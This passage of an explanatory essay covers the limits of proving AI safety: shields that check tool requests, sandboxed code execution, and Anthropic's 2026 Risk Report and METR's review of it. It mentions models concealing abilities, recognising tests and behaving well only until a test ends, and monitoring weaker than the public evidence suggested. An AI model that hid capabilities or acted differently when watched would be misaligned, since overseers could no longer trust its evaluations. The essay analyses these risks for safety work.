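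Engineers can avoid one of these translations by having the shield check the tool request itself. If the robot's arm responds only to requests that name a patient and a medicine, the shield can check what the arm will do, regardless of what the model wrote about its plan. People still have to translate the hospital's rules, but they can do this once and review the result carefully.

Undecidability matters in practice again when the tool runs code. No checker can determine, for every script the model might submit, whether it would delete the patient records. The engineers can avoid having to determine this by running the script in an environment that has no access to the records, and relying on a verified kernel such as seL4 to maintain the separation. Some useful scripts will then fail, just as the cautious policy on medicines prevented some justified deliveries.

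### How developers argue that their models are safe

Companies that build the leading models don't claim to have proofs of their general behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests its case about misalignment, roughly the danger that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Further claims concern monitoring and other measures that might prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

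This would count as verification under the Singapore document's definition, which includes "qualitative or quantitative justifications" as well as guarantees. But it isn't a mathematical proof. The claims are worded with terms such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely", and the evidence for them comes largely from observing models.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't yet capable enough, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's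 methods would detect a higher risk. They also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change before publication. Their main reason for agreeing will become weaker as models become more capable, whereas a proof about a guard doesn't depend on how capable the reasoner is.

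Anthropic lists the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognises a test could behave well until the test ends, like the robot in Wiedermann and van Leeuwen's proof, so tests give only limited evidence of how it will behave afterwards. A proof about the network would avoid this problem because it would cover every input, whether or not the model takes it for a test.

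### Which obstacle matters most?

The first obstacle to proving broad claims about safety is that nobody knows how to write them as formulas. Suppose Anthropic had a machine that could instantly answer any precisely stated question about any program. Turing proved that no such machine can exist, but one would remove the problems of undecidability and network size. Anthropic could ask it whether an agent will ever request a payment without a matching approval in its records. But Anthropic still couldn't ask whether the model is misaligned or will ever cause a catastrophe, because it couldn't state those questions precisely.

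When engineers want to prove a precise property of the network itself, such as that it never outputs a certain password, the main obstacle is the network's size. The question is decidable if the context is limited, but current verifiers only work on transformers with tens of thousands of parameters. For this property, a filter that searches each output for the password is far easier to verify than the model.

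Undecidability matters least of the three. It rules out a checker that correctly judges every script or every set of instructions, but engineers can usually restrict what the agent can do instead. It would be a serious obstacle only if a hospital let the model run any code with full access to the records and still wanted an automatic guarantee every time.
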